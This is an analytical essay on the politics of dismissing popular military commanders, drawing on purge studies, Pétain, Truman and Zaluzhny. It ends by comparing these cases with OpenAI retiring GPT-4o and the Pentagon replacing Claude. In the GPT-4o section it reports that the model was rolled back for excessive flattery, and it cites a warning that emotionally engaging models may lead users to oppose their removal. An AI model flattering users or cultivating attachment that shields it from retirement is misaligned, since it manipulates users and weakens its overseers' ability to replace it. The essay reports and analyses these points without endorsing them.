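The distortion is extreme in Sudduth's own model, where the ruler and the elites know each other's strength exactly. The ruler therefore never purges more than the elites will tolerate, and no purge ever causes a coup. Every purge on record in that world would be safe, but it would be a serious mistake to conclude that a ruler could safely purge anyone he liked.

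In her actual data, purges are associated with about 1.5 times the odds of a successful coup, but the uncertainty ranges from slightly lower odds to nearly three times the odds. Since rulers avoid the riskiest purges, a purge carried out without regard to risk is probably more dangerous than this estimate.

Some rulers do misjudge the risk. In Uganda, Milton Obote tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin, who overthrew him in 1971. In Guinea-Bissau, João Bernardo Vieira dismissed his chief of staff, Ansumane Mané, in 1998, and Mané and his supporters promptly rebelled. Sudduth discusses both cases, along with Sharif's dismissal of Musharraf.

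Other failures are missing from counts of dismissals because no dismissal took place. The Kaiser never tried to remove Hindenburg, and Boumediene overthrew Ben Bella in 1965 before Ben Bella could dismiss him. Powell and Thyne leave plots and rumours out of their list of coups, partly because governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression. This is sensible, but it means that if the police caught the conspirators in time, a dismissal followed by a serious conspiracy looks as safe as one that met no opposition.

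A bias in the other direction arises when a ruler dismisses a general because he has heard that the general is already planning a coup. If the coup then happens, the dismissal may appear to have caused it, even though it would have happened anyway. This could easily be true of some famous failed dismissals, including that of Musharraf, whose fellow commanders may have been preparing for months. The first bias is probably larger, because rulers leave dangerous generals alone much more often than they confront them at the last moment, but nobody has measured either.

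A better test would compare what armies did when their generals left for reasons unrelated to the danger of a coup, such as reaching a fixed retirement age, finishing a set term or falling ill. Even this test would be limited, because generals who leave on schedule have less to resent than those a ruler singles out.

### American presidents and their defence officials

American presidents have little reason to fear a coup, so they are more likely to avoid dismissing officials with friends in Congress or the press. *American Civil–Military Relations and Presidential Power of Removal* (Snyder, 2023) covers all senior American defence officials, civilian and military, from 1947 to 2021.

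Snyder expected presidents to be less willing to dismiss officials when the Senate might reject their choice of successor, but found little evidence of this. George W. Bush replaced Donald Rumsfeld, his defence secretary, just after the November 2006 elections, in which his party lost control of the Senate. He could have acted earlier, when his party would have handled the confirmation. Like Lincoln, he waited until after an election to remove the main representative of an unpopular policy, and it is not obvious that waiting helped his party.

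Presidents were more likely to remove officials whom they or a president of their own party had appointed. They removed civilians and officers at similar rates overall but by different means, and officers seemed to have some protection from the harsher ones. In 2007, for instance, Rumsfeld's successor, Robert Gates, declined to nominate General Peter Pace for another term as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to avoid a difficult confirmation, so Pace lost his position without being fired.

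According to Snyder, this protection may keep the officer corps out of party politics, but it also weakens the threat of dismissal. In Feaver's theory, that threat is one of the main reasons officers do what civilians want.

The dismissals since then look different. In February 2025 Donald Trump fired General Charles Q. Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and Admiral Lisa Franchetti, the head of the Navy. The removals continued in 2026 and included General Randy George, the Army chief of staff. Joe Biden had nominated all three to those posts, so their dismissals do not fit Snyder's finding that presidents mostly remove their own side's appointees. (Trump himself had chosen Brown to lead the Air Force in 2020.) Trump's administration also removed all three before their terms ended.

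These dismissals suggest that senior officers had been protected mostly by presidents' reluctance to face the political consequences of firing them, since the law did not stop Trump. But George, like the officers Trump dismissed in 2025, had no recent victory to his credit, so his dismissal was no harder a test of civilian control than theirs.

### Pétain and the political value of Verdun

Philippe Pétain is one of the few commanders whose credit for a victory economists have tried to measure. He directed the defence of Verdun from late February to the start of May 1916, and the French public came to credit him with saving the city. In July 1940, after Germany defeated France, parliament voted full powers to Pétain, then 84. He set up the authoritarian Vichy regime, which collaborated with the Nazis.

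*Heroes and Villains* (Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues, 2023) compares the home towns of regiments that served at Verdun under Pétain's direct command with otherwise similar towns nearby. Each regiment drew its original recruits from particular places. The army rotated its regiments through Verdun to rest them, and whether a regiment arrived while Pétain was in command was largely a matter of timing. This helps separate the effect of Verdun from other reasons for admiring Pétain, which a simple comparison of his admirers with everyone else would not do, because conservatives might have admired him anyway.

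They combined regimental histories with election results for almost 35,000 municipalities and a French intelligence list of 95,314 people accused of collaborating with the Germans. The two groups of towns had voted in much the same way in 1914. Later they diverged:

- In 1936, the towns linked to Pétain gave the right a 7.7% higher vote in the first round of the parliamentary election.
- Two days before the second round, Pétain gave a newspaper interview against the left, and these towns then swung towards the right by a further seven percentage points.
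- Under Vichy, they produced about 7% to 9% more listed collaborators per person than comparable towns.

Pétain's reputation alone does not explain the pattern. In an earlier version of *Heroes and Villains* (2020), Cagé and colleagues report no similar effect in towns whose regiments had served under him elsewhere or had reached Verdun after he moved on. They also found none for Ferdinand Foch, the other great French commander of the war, who died in 1929. They conclude that the effect needed both a living hero who took a political position and a group of ordinary veterans who shared the credit with him. Those veterans had a stake in Pétain's reputation, because their own service at Verdun would be worth less if he was a traitor.

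If this is right, a commander's credit can go unused for years and still give him political power once he takes a side. Public excitement about MacArthur had faded within a year of his dismissal, but Pétain's reputation was still influential 24 years after Verdun. A government that retires a hero peacefully may therefore have to deal with him again after a later crisis.

However, French historians have criticized the data, a dispute that the statistician Andrew Gelman describes in a blog post also called *Heroes and Villains* (2024). By 1916, heavy losses had led to regiments mixing men from different areas. Among infantrymen called up in 1914 through the Châteauroux recruiting office who had died by the end of 1916, only about 10% were serving in the town's own regiment when they died. Many towns that the study links to Pétain may therefore have sent few men to serve under him at Verdun.

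Cagé and colleagues replied that this mixing would make them underestimate the true effect. Gelman accepts that this should hold on average, if the errors are unrelated to later politics. But a weaker signal is also easier to confuse with random variation or with other differences between regions. His concern is greater because the towns form large blocks on the map, so the study has far fewer than 35,000 independent comparisons.

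The list of collaborators is also doubtful. It includes 9,403 members of the French Popular Party, a fascist party that historians think had 40,000 to 50,000. The list averages fewer than three names per municipality, so a difference of a few per cent could reflect where the investigators looked rather than where the collaborators lived. The sociologist David Weakliem, whom Gelman quotes, finds "only weak evidence, at best" of an effect on collaboration.

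The voting results seem more reliable because they do not depend on the list, though they rely on the same link between towns and regiments. Even if correct, they measure only the extra influence Pétain had in some towns. All of France knew about Verdun, and comparing French towns cannot show how much that helped him in July 1940.

### The five conditions in the data

The evidence is strongest for obedience of the force, though it is indirect. Dictators purge more when officers are unlikely to unite against them, and Chinese emperors seem to have worried most about men who had commanded troops. But none of the researchers asked soldiers beforehand whom they would follow. They infer obedience from budgets, past coups or later events, and inferring it from later events is circular.

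There is some evidence that rulers remove commanders more readily when a successor is ready. New dictators tend to keep colleagues who run the armed forces, which suggests that they worry about losing experienced people, and the Red Army's losses in 1941 show the harm that a shortage of such people might do. Neither study measured whether a particular replacement could do the job. Stalin's purge also suggests that a ready successor isn't necessary, since he removed hundreds of generals without good substitutes and stayed in power.

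Snyder's results suggest that presidents do not let the Senate's likely reaction decide whether they remove someone. The Pétain study suggests that a hero can influence how people vote, but France had not dismissed Pétain, so the study does not show how many votes a government loses by removing a hero.

The value of a safe exit is harder to assess. The founders Goldring and Matthews studied went to prison more often than into comfortable retirement, and the regimes mostly survived removing them. That could mean generous treatment is unnecessary, or that rulers punish only those who can no longer resist. *Purging Militaries* records whether each purge was violent, so researchers could at least compare how often officers fought back. They would still need to know what each officer expected when the order came, which newspapers seldom report.

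None of the studies tests the effect of legal authority to dismiss commanders. American presidents had that authority throughout the period Snyder studied, so he could not compare them with presidents who lacked it. The purge datasets record who lost office and sometimes why, but not whether the ruler had a recognised right to dismiss them or whether anyone disputed that right.

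## Opinion polls and survey experiments on popular commanders

Polls can measure how popular an officer was with the public, which datasets on purges do not. The best-polled recent case is Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky's dismissal of his commander-in-chief, Valerii Zaluzhny, in February 2024. Most of the research on why leaders fear dismissing popular commanders is American.

### How presidents avoid a split with their generals

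In *Bargaining with the Military*, the political scientist Andrew Payne (2023) studied how George W. Bush and Barack Obama handled the military during the Iraq War. He used declassified documents and dozens of interviews, including with three commanders of the coalition forces and several members of the Joint Chiefs. He thinks presidents need a lot of political capital to use Feaver and Kohn's "right to be wrong".

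In polls during the war, an average of 76% of Americans had high confidence in the military, compared with 40% for the presidency. Officers who disagree with the president can use this advantage by talking to reporters, or by letting members of Congress and retired generals speak for them. They can also delay his orders. Even an officer who does none of this can cause trouble, because his advice might leak. In 2011 Admiral Michael Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote to the White House that keeping fewer than 10,000 troops in Iraq risked failure. Mullen says he was only giving military advice, but Obama's staff thought critics in Congress would use the memo against them.

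Payne identifies four ways in which the two presidents avoided an open split:

- Deferring means letting the generals decide. By June 2006 Bush had concluded that the strategy of George Casey, his commander in Iraq, could not work, but in July he still told reporters that he relied on Casey's judgement.
- Horse-trading means bargaining over the details or offering something else in return. Bush promised a larger Army and Marine Corps to service chiefs who doubted his plan to send five more brigades, known as the surge.
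- Side-stepping means finding officers who already agree. Bush's staff consulted David Petraeus, who was then outside the chain of command, and a retired general, Jack Keane. Obama's staff went around Mullen to his deputy, James Cartwright.
- Stacking the deck means getting the generals to recommend what the president already wants. In October 2006 Bush's national security adviser gave the chairman of the Joint Chiefs a study of a possible surge, hoping that the idea would come back as military advice.

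Truman stacked the deck in April 1951, when he hid his decision to dismiss MacArthur until his advisers had recommended it.

Bush overruled the chiefs and replaced Casey with Petraeus only after the midterm elections of November 2006. Payne thinks presidents worry most when the generals agree with the president's political opponents. Bush faced that situation before the midterms, because leading Democrats, like the generals, wanted fewer troops in Iraq.

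Petraeus is the closest example of a popular commander in Payne's study. The White House had lost credibility on Iraq and used him as its spokesman, which gave him power over how quickly the troops came home. When Robert Gates, the defence secretary, pressed him in 2007 about the pace of withdrawal, Petraeus replied, "You know, I could make your life miserable", which Gates took as a threat. So a government that uses a general's reputation to sell its policy may make him harder to remove later.

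Payne built his four categories from one war and leaves wider testing to others. His witnesses were describing their own conduct, often years later. He writes mostly about overruling generals rather than removing them, and Casey, the commander Bush did replace, had no great public following.

### Whether officers can change people's minds

In the summer of 2012, James Golby, Kyle Dropp and Peter Feaver surveyed 5,500 American adults about possible interventions abroad, and told some of them what senior officers thought. Hearing that officers were opposed lowered support by 7 percentage points, and hearing that they were in favour raised it by 3, according to CNAS's *Public Endorsements by Senior Military Influence American Attitudes* (2013). In *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force* (2018), based on nearly 12,000 interviews, they again found that opposition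 had the larger effect. Opposition seemed to reduce support mainly by making a mission look less legitimate, and to a lesser extent by making it look likely to fail.

If the same is true of dismissals, generals' objections would hurt a leader more than their approval would help. A modest effect of seven points could change the majority view when opinion is closely divided, but it is far too small to explain the 66% to 25% majority against Truman in 1951.

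Many Americans also say that presidents should often defer to officers. Ronald Krebs, Robert Ralston and Aaron Rapport, whose survey Payne cites, questioned 1,921 people in June 2019. Nearly 40% said that if senior officers support a mission, the president should approve it even if he thinks it is not worthwhile. Just over half said he should reject a mission that officers oppose, even if he favours it.

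Much of this deference depended on who was president. Krebs and his colleagues repeated a question from 2013 and compared how many people thought that in wartime the president should "basically follow the advice of the generals":

| Year and president | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 2013, Obama | 34% | 9% |
| 2019, Trump | 11% | 28% |

Republicans still trusted the military more than Democrats did in 2019, but they did not want it to restrain Trump. A president's own voters will therefore probably forgive him fairly easily for dismissing a popular general. The other party's voters may become more attached to military judgement.

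Estimates of the public's overall deference to generals vary widely with the question. Payne cites a survey in which 83% of the public wanted the president to follow the generals in wartime, up from 67% in 1998. In the 2013 survey, only 18% chose that answer from four options. The most popular option, at 41%, was that the president should set broad objectives and leave the details to the generals. People may agree with a statement presented alone but prefer a milder one when given several, so the 83% figure probably overstates how much deference people want.

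Deference to the military seems to have grown since the late 1990s, when about 30% of both Republicans and Democrats strongly agreed that civilians should have the final say on using force. By 2021 the figures were 15% of Republicans and 24% of Democrats, according to an article in War on the Rocks. The larger fall among Republicans fits the partisan pattern, since Joe Biden was president by then, but partisanship does not explain why the share fell in both parties.

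Blagden, Krebs and Ralston, writing after Labour returned to power in 2024, found that many Britons, like many Americans, think civilians should defer to the military on whether to use force. *Do Soldiers Get a Say?*, a study of four democracies by Krebs, Ralston and colleagues, found that people care what ordinary soldiers think of an operation, partly out of empathy and partly because they expect willing soldiers to fight better. None of these surveys covered dismissals, but by the same logic, a dismissal that soldiers openly resent might lose a leader more public support than one they accept.

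### Zaluzhny's dismissal

Zaluzhny had led Ukraine's armed forces since July 2021, and many Ukrainians gave him much of the credit for stopping the Russian advance on Kyiv in 2022. On 8 February 2024, after a large counter-offensive had failed in 2023 and after months of speculation about a rift between the two men, Zelensky replaced him with Oleksandr Syrskyi, the commander of the ground forces. The next day Zelensky awarded Zaluzhny the title of Hero of Ukraine (The Kyiv Independent, 2024).

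Two months earlier, the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) had asked people how they would feel if Zaluzhny left. According to UNN, a Ukrainian news agency, 72% answered negatively, 2% positively and 21% neutrally. At the time, 92% of Ukrainians trusted him.

KIIS happened to be polling again in the week of the dismissal, so its results can be split into interviews before and after it. LB.ua (2024) gives the figures for trust in Zelensky:

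| Date | Trusted Zelensky |
|---|---|
| February 2022, before the invasion | 37% |
| May 2022 | 90% |
| December 2023 | 77% |
| 5–8 February 2024, before the dismissal | 65% |
| 9–10 February 2024, after the dismissal | 60% |

Zelensky's rating fell by 17 points between December and 10 February, but 12 points of that fall came before he dismissed anyone. The rumours about Zaluzhny, the difficult situation at the front, doubts about American aid and corruption scandals may each have caused some of the earlier fall.

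Even the last five points are uncertain. KIIS interviewed 1,202 people, 874 of them before the dismissal, according to RBC-Ukraine (2024), which leaves 328 afterwards. The margin of error on the difference is about

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35/874 + 0.60 × 0.40/328) ≈ 0.06,

or six points either way, and slightly more if we allow for weighting. The true effect could be nothing at all, or a loss of about eleven points. Emotions were also running high that week, as KIIS's director, Anton Grushetskyi, warned.

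Still, the loss was small compared with the 72% who had said they would view Zaluzhny's departure negatively. Most people who disliked the decision evidently still trusted Zelensky. Polls on whether people would object to a dismissal therefore greatly overstate how many supporters the leader will lose.

Re: Russia (2024) judged that Zelensky had "effectively lost this duel". It expected his falling ratings to make it harder for him to stay on after his term ended that May. But in the same month 69% of Ukrainians wanted him to remain until the end of the war, and he did. He was also safer than most elected leaders because martial law prohibits elections, so voters who were angry about Zaluzhny could not vote him out.

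The public knew much less about Zaluzhny's successor, Syrskyi. In February 2024, 40% trusted Syrskyi, 21% did not and 35% knew nothing about him, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *40% of Ukrainians trust new Commander-in-Chief, 90% maintain support for former chief* (2024). 94% trusted Zaluzhny. Among people who had heard of Syrskyi, about six in ten trusted him. A successor apparently doesn't need to be nearly as famous as his predecessor to take over, at least when the army accepts him.

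### The ambassador

Zelensky then made Zaluzhny ambassador to the United Kingdom, which gave him a safe exit but also sidelined him, far from the army and Ukrainian politics. We don't know whether anyone had promised him a post before he gave up his command, so we can't tell how much the prospect of one influenced him.

His popularity has declined slowly. The table combines polls by two firms, KIIS and Rating, so small differences between rows may come from the change of pollster. The later figures are from Kizilov's *Survey shows 65% of Ukrainians trust Zelenskyy* (2025), Vesti.az's *Опрос* (2026), *Зеленський — четвертий* (2026) and 24 Канал's *Зеленський, Залужний чи Буданов* (2026).

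| Date | Pollster | Trusted Zaluzhny | Trusted Zelensky |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | KIIS | 92% | 77% |
| February 2024 | KIIS | 94% | 64% |
| February 2025 | Rating | 76% | 65% |
| June 2026 | KIIS | 73% | 61% |
| August 2026 | KIIS | 66% | 56% |
| November 2026 | Rating | 65% | 59% |

Trust in Zaluzhny has fallen nearly 30 points since his dismissal, while trust in Zelensky is only slightly below its level that week. Zaluzhny was still more trusted than Zelensky after almost three years out of command. The excitement about MacArthur faded much sooner, though MacArthur, unlike Zaluzhny, had to defend an unpopular plan in public.

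Trust in Zaluzhny has not turned into votes, however. In Rating's November poll, 31% said they would vote for Zelensky in the first round of a presidential election and 18.6% for Zaluzhny. Similarly, in 1945 most people approved of Churchill, but far fewer planned to vote for his party. Grushetskyi told the German broadcaster DW that comparing Zaluzhny with politicians was a mistake, because he had not declared any political ambitions. That objection weakened in July 2026, when *Présidentielle en Ukraine* (Noude, 2026) reported that Zaluzhny had told Zelensky he would be ready to run if there were elections that autumn. Zaluzhny's trust rating fell by seven points between June and August, perhaps because he now looked more like a politician, but Zelensky's also fell, by five.

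Zelensky's own rating seems to depend more on foreign pressure than on his treatment of Zaluzhny. In October 2026, during a dispute with the United States, KIIS again had interviews from before and after the news. Grushetskyi (2026), in *Dynamics of trust in President V. Zelenskyy*, reports that trust in the president rose from 43% on 8–9 October to 57% on 10–16 October. He thinks this was mostly people rallying behind their leader. Part of the rise may come from survey timing, since Zelensky tends to score slightly lower in the first days of a survey. In February 2024 Zelensky scored lower in the last days, so the same bias, if present, would have hidden part of the damage from the dismissal.

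Popularity can also fall much faster than Zaluzhny's has. Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister, had 63% trust in the KIIS poll that Ukrainian media reported on 10 August 2026. By 24 August he had lost his job, and Meduza (2026) described an unpublished poll that put him third in a presidential race with 16%. In November, Rating found that 31% trusted him and 3.1% would vote for him. The pollsters and their methods differ, so the real fall may be smaller. But Fedorov was a civilian, and the public may not have connected him with a particular victory as it did Zaluzhny with Kyiv.

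### Soldiers, and the cost of keeping a general

KIIS interviews adults by mobile phone across government-controlled Ukraine. Its published results do not show how soldiers felt, and nobody asked them whether they would follow Syrskyi. The Kennan Institute's blog mentions "some bitterness among army personnel" after the dismissal, but soldiers can be bitter and still obey orders, as McClellan's men did.

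Better questions would not entirely solve this. Few officers would tell a stranger on the telephone that they might disobey the president, especially in wartime. If many did, publishing the result could be dangerous for the reason Singh gives, since each of them would learn that others might disobey too.

Polls also can't show how much support Zelensky would have lost by keeping Zaluzhny. Zelensky's support was already falling quickly in the two months before the dismissal. If the quarrel had continued, or if the army had suffered more defeats under a commander he no longer trusted, he might have lost more than five points. He might also have faced a stronger rival, since a general who is still winning battles appeals more to voters than an ambassador does. Or the two men might have made up, and Ukraine might have fought better. To estimate how much support a leader loses by dismissing a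 general, researchers would need to find similar leaders who kept similar generals, and there are very few of those.

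## Withdrawing AI systems that people relied on

Two withdrawals come closest to removing an AI credited with victory, but each had only some of the features that would make that difficult. ChatGPT users liked the model GPT-4o so much that they got OpenAI to bring it back, but it was a consumer product. The US military used Anthropic's Claude in wartime and then replaced it, but the public knew very little about what Claude had done in the war.

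### GPT-4o's first withdrawal

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, launched GPT-4o in May 2024. On 7 August 2025 it released GPT-5 and took GPT-4o away from most users the same day. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that the change came without warning and that complaints quickly filled ChatGPT's forum on Reddit. Some users had built their work around the older model. Others felt they had lost something like a friend, and one wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Three days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring the model back and called its sudden removal a mistake. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that only paying subscribers got it back.

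Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language #keep4o posts on X from the first days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13% described depending on it for work. Among posts that complained about losing a choice, 28% used the language of rights or demanded a say in OpenAI's decisions, compared with 15% of the other posts. The figure was 52% among the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed". Expressions of grief showed no such pattern.

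This suggests that the way OpenAI removed the model helped turn private disappointment into a political demand, but the evidence is weak. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and the two measures overlap, because someone who complains about losing a choice is already close to making a claim about rights.

Surprise had helped Lincoln and Khrushchev, but OpenAI had less to gain from it because GPT-4o was not going to organise resistance to its removal. The lack of notice mostly gave users another reason to complain.

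### The second withdrawal

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did not reverse the decision.

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | 15 days |
| Successor | GPT-5, released the same day | GPT-5.2, which most users had already adopted |
| Following | GPT-4o had been the default model | About 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day |
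| Result | OpenAI restored it within days | It stayed retired |

OpenAI explained that some subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It used their complaints to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and added settings for ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. Lincoln similarly restored McClellan to command before removing him for good.

OpenAI had also reduced GPT-4o's role before retiring it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that from September 2025, ChatGPT could switch a conversation about a sensitive or emotional subject to another model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. This was a kind of sidelining, since users could still select GPT-4o but it no longer handled all of their conversations. The ones it lost were probably those its most attached users cared about.

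The 0.1% figure makes GPT-4o's following look smaller than it was. Because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, most users could not have chosen it. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so 0.1% could still have been several hundred thousand people.

The second protest was larger. Wu collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026, written by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Daily posting rose quickly after the January announcement and peaked around the retirement. The hashtag was new in August and the count excludes complaints on Reddit, so the first protest may have been larger than it looks. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28% argued that nothing else was an adequate replacement, despite the improvements in its successors.

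OpenAI gave way to the smaller protest and ignored the larger one. It probably paid more attention to how many customers it might lose than to how many posts they wrote. The amount of notice, the successor and the size of the following all changed between the two attempts, so we can't be sure which mattered most. My best guess is the smaller following, because two weeks' notice did not calm the remaining users and many of them rejected the successor.

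A government could copy this approach by offering alternatives and waiting for people to move to them. But OpenAI waited six months, which might be too long if the AI were dangerous. Platformer recommends at least several months' notice before a company withdraws a model, except when there is a risk of catastrophic harm.

### A disputed model with loyal users

Wu notes that OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering, and that the company later said GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". In November an OpenAI employee who posts as roon called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. But OpenAI's January announcement did not give safety as a reason for retiring the model.

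*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of successive GPT models, cites a researcher's warning that a model designed to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If so, an AI could gain political protection without planning to, because users would defend it if they liked how it treated them, much as McClellan's soldiers loved him for taking care of them. Neither Lai nor Wu tested whether GPT-4o's own replies encouraged anyone to protest.

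Retiring GPT-4o was still far easier than removing a popular general. OpenAI controlled access to the model and could cut it off without the users' cooperation, so it didn't have to worry about whether troops would obey. Users credited GPT-4o with helping them personally, not with saving their country. The withdrawal was also partial, because OpenAI initially left software developers' access unchanged.

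### Claude's use in wartime

The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon also had special versions called Claude Gov. It seems to have been happy with Claude. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

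Press reports link Claude to the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), these reports said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, the contractor behind the Maven Smart System, about its technology's role. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions about an operation made him doubt whether the company would keep its software running. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

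American forces then used Claude in the war with Iran, where it helped analyse intelligence through Maven. How much it contributed is unclear, even to Anthropic, which could not directly see how the military used its model. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played in a strike that killed 120 children at an Iranian school. The same month, a senior Pentagon official said the military had used Grok, a rival model from Elon Musk's xAI, in strikes on Iran, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026).

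Soldiers and newspaper readers knew that MacArthur had commanded the landing at Inchon. Even if the public had wanted to credit an AI with victory, it would have had trouble deciding which one, because Claude was one component of a secret system and at least one rival model was also in use during the war.

### The contract dispute

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Hegseth replied that he had other suppliers who would never claim a veto over the military. The Pentagon was pressing four leading AI companies to accept similar terms, according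 to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

Amodei did not dispute civilian control. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as writing that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one, but it wanted to keep Claude without the restrictions.

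On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts over dangers such as spying or sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats seem contradictory, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

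Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth gave the company six months to hand over its work to another provider, according to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). He made the formal finding on 3 March. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, by 2 September.

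### The court rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company had to challenge him in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in California | Judge Rita Lin rules for Anthropic at an early stage |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington | Three judges refuse to suspend the other designation while the case continues |
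| 27 August | District court | Lin finds the designation before her unlawful |
| 25 September | Appeals court | The judges uphold the other designation by 2–1 |

In her August ruling, Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. The Pentagon had backed away from its claim that the company could secretly reach into a deployed system, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. Lin noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban, telling it "we are very close here", and was still discussing its newer model, Mythos. She thought this made little sense if officials really expected sabotage.

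The appeals court was interpreting a broader 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic's motives did not matter, because the law covered anyone who could manipulate a product to stop it performing its function. The company had no remote off switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour whenever it trained a new version, and the military could not keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was about sabotage and deception, not a contractor that openly enforced limits in its contract.

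On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it reversed rulings for the executive in three earlier cases.

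Even a complete court victory for Anthropic would not put Claude back into Maven, since Lin herself wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier. The government clearly had the legal authority to stop using Claude, and the dispute in court was over how far it could punish Anthropic. The war also helped the government's case. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that in April the appeals judges cited "an active military conflict" as one reason for refusing to intervene. Truman and Lincoln, by contrast, had treated war as a reason to delay removing their commanders.

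### The switch to other models

Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks. According to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), OpenAI said it had sought similar protections against surveillance and autonomous weapons. It later had to amend the agreement, and Altman admitted the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Scientific American says OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's terms, then added limits on surveillance under pressure from staff and the public. In both accounts, the Pentagon's replacement for Anthropic ended up wanting some of the same restrictions.

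OpenAI had signed a contract, but its model was not ready to replace Anthropic's. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in Iran. Stone's *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (2026) reports that generals suddenly began calling small defence AI companies. Meanwhile, American forces kept using a product that their own department had declared a security risk, a contradiction that Anthropic's lawyers pointed out in court.

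Accounts conflict over how the phase-out ended. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. According to Vincent, he said all the work in Maven had moved "months ago". On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, which the Pentagon confirmed; Prensa Libre carries the article in Spanish as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). But according to hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026), the BBC's sources, who included former military staff and contractors, said the military had still been actively using Claude to analyse data the week before.

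Analysing data was Claude's job in Maven, so this is hard to reconcile with what Michael said. He may have meant that Maven's main tasks had moved while some users kept the old model. Or the sources may have been describing part of the remaining 10%, outside Maven. Michael was presenting the move as a success, so he had a reason to make it sound finished, and outsiders can't check the classified systems. If the Pentagon's October statement is right, the military stopped using Claude about a month after the 180-day limit.

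The process took just over seven months from Trump's order, while MacArthur handed over his command within hours. A new general inherits his predecessor's staff, maps and procedures, but when an organisation replaces an AI model, someone has to install the new one on secure networks and check that the tools built around the old one still work. Vincent writes that Claude was already deeply intertwined with the systems of the military and its contractors when the talks broke down.

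Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake and said the Pentagon now wanted several. He also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster, but he was summarizing their opinions, not reporting a performance test. Another US official told Vincent that with Claude at home they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. That official was comparing Claude with GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform for unclassified work. GenAI.mil could not build agents or read email, so the difference may have had little to do with the models.

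### Company and machine

Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians. They were supporting a company in a legal dispute, whereas GPT-4o's users wanted a particular model back. Claude's removal from Maven seems to have prompted no protest like #keep4o, though soldiers could hardly have organised one about a classified system. Replacing an AI that voters thought had saved them would therefore be much harder politically than replacing Claude was.

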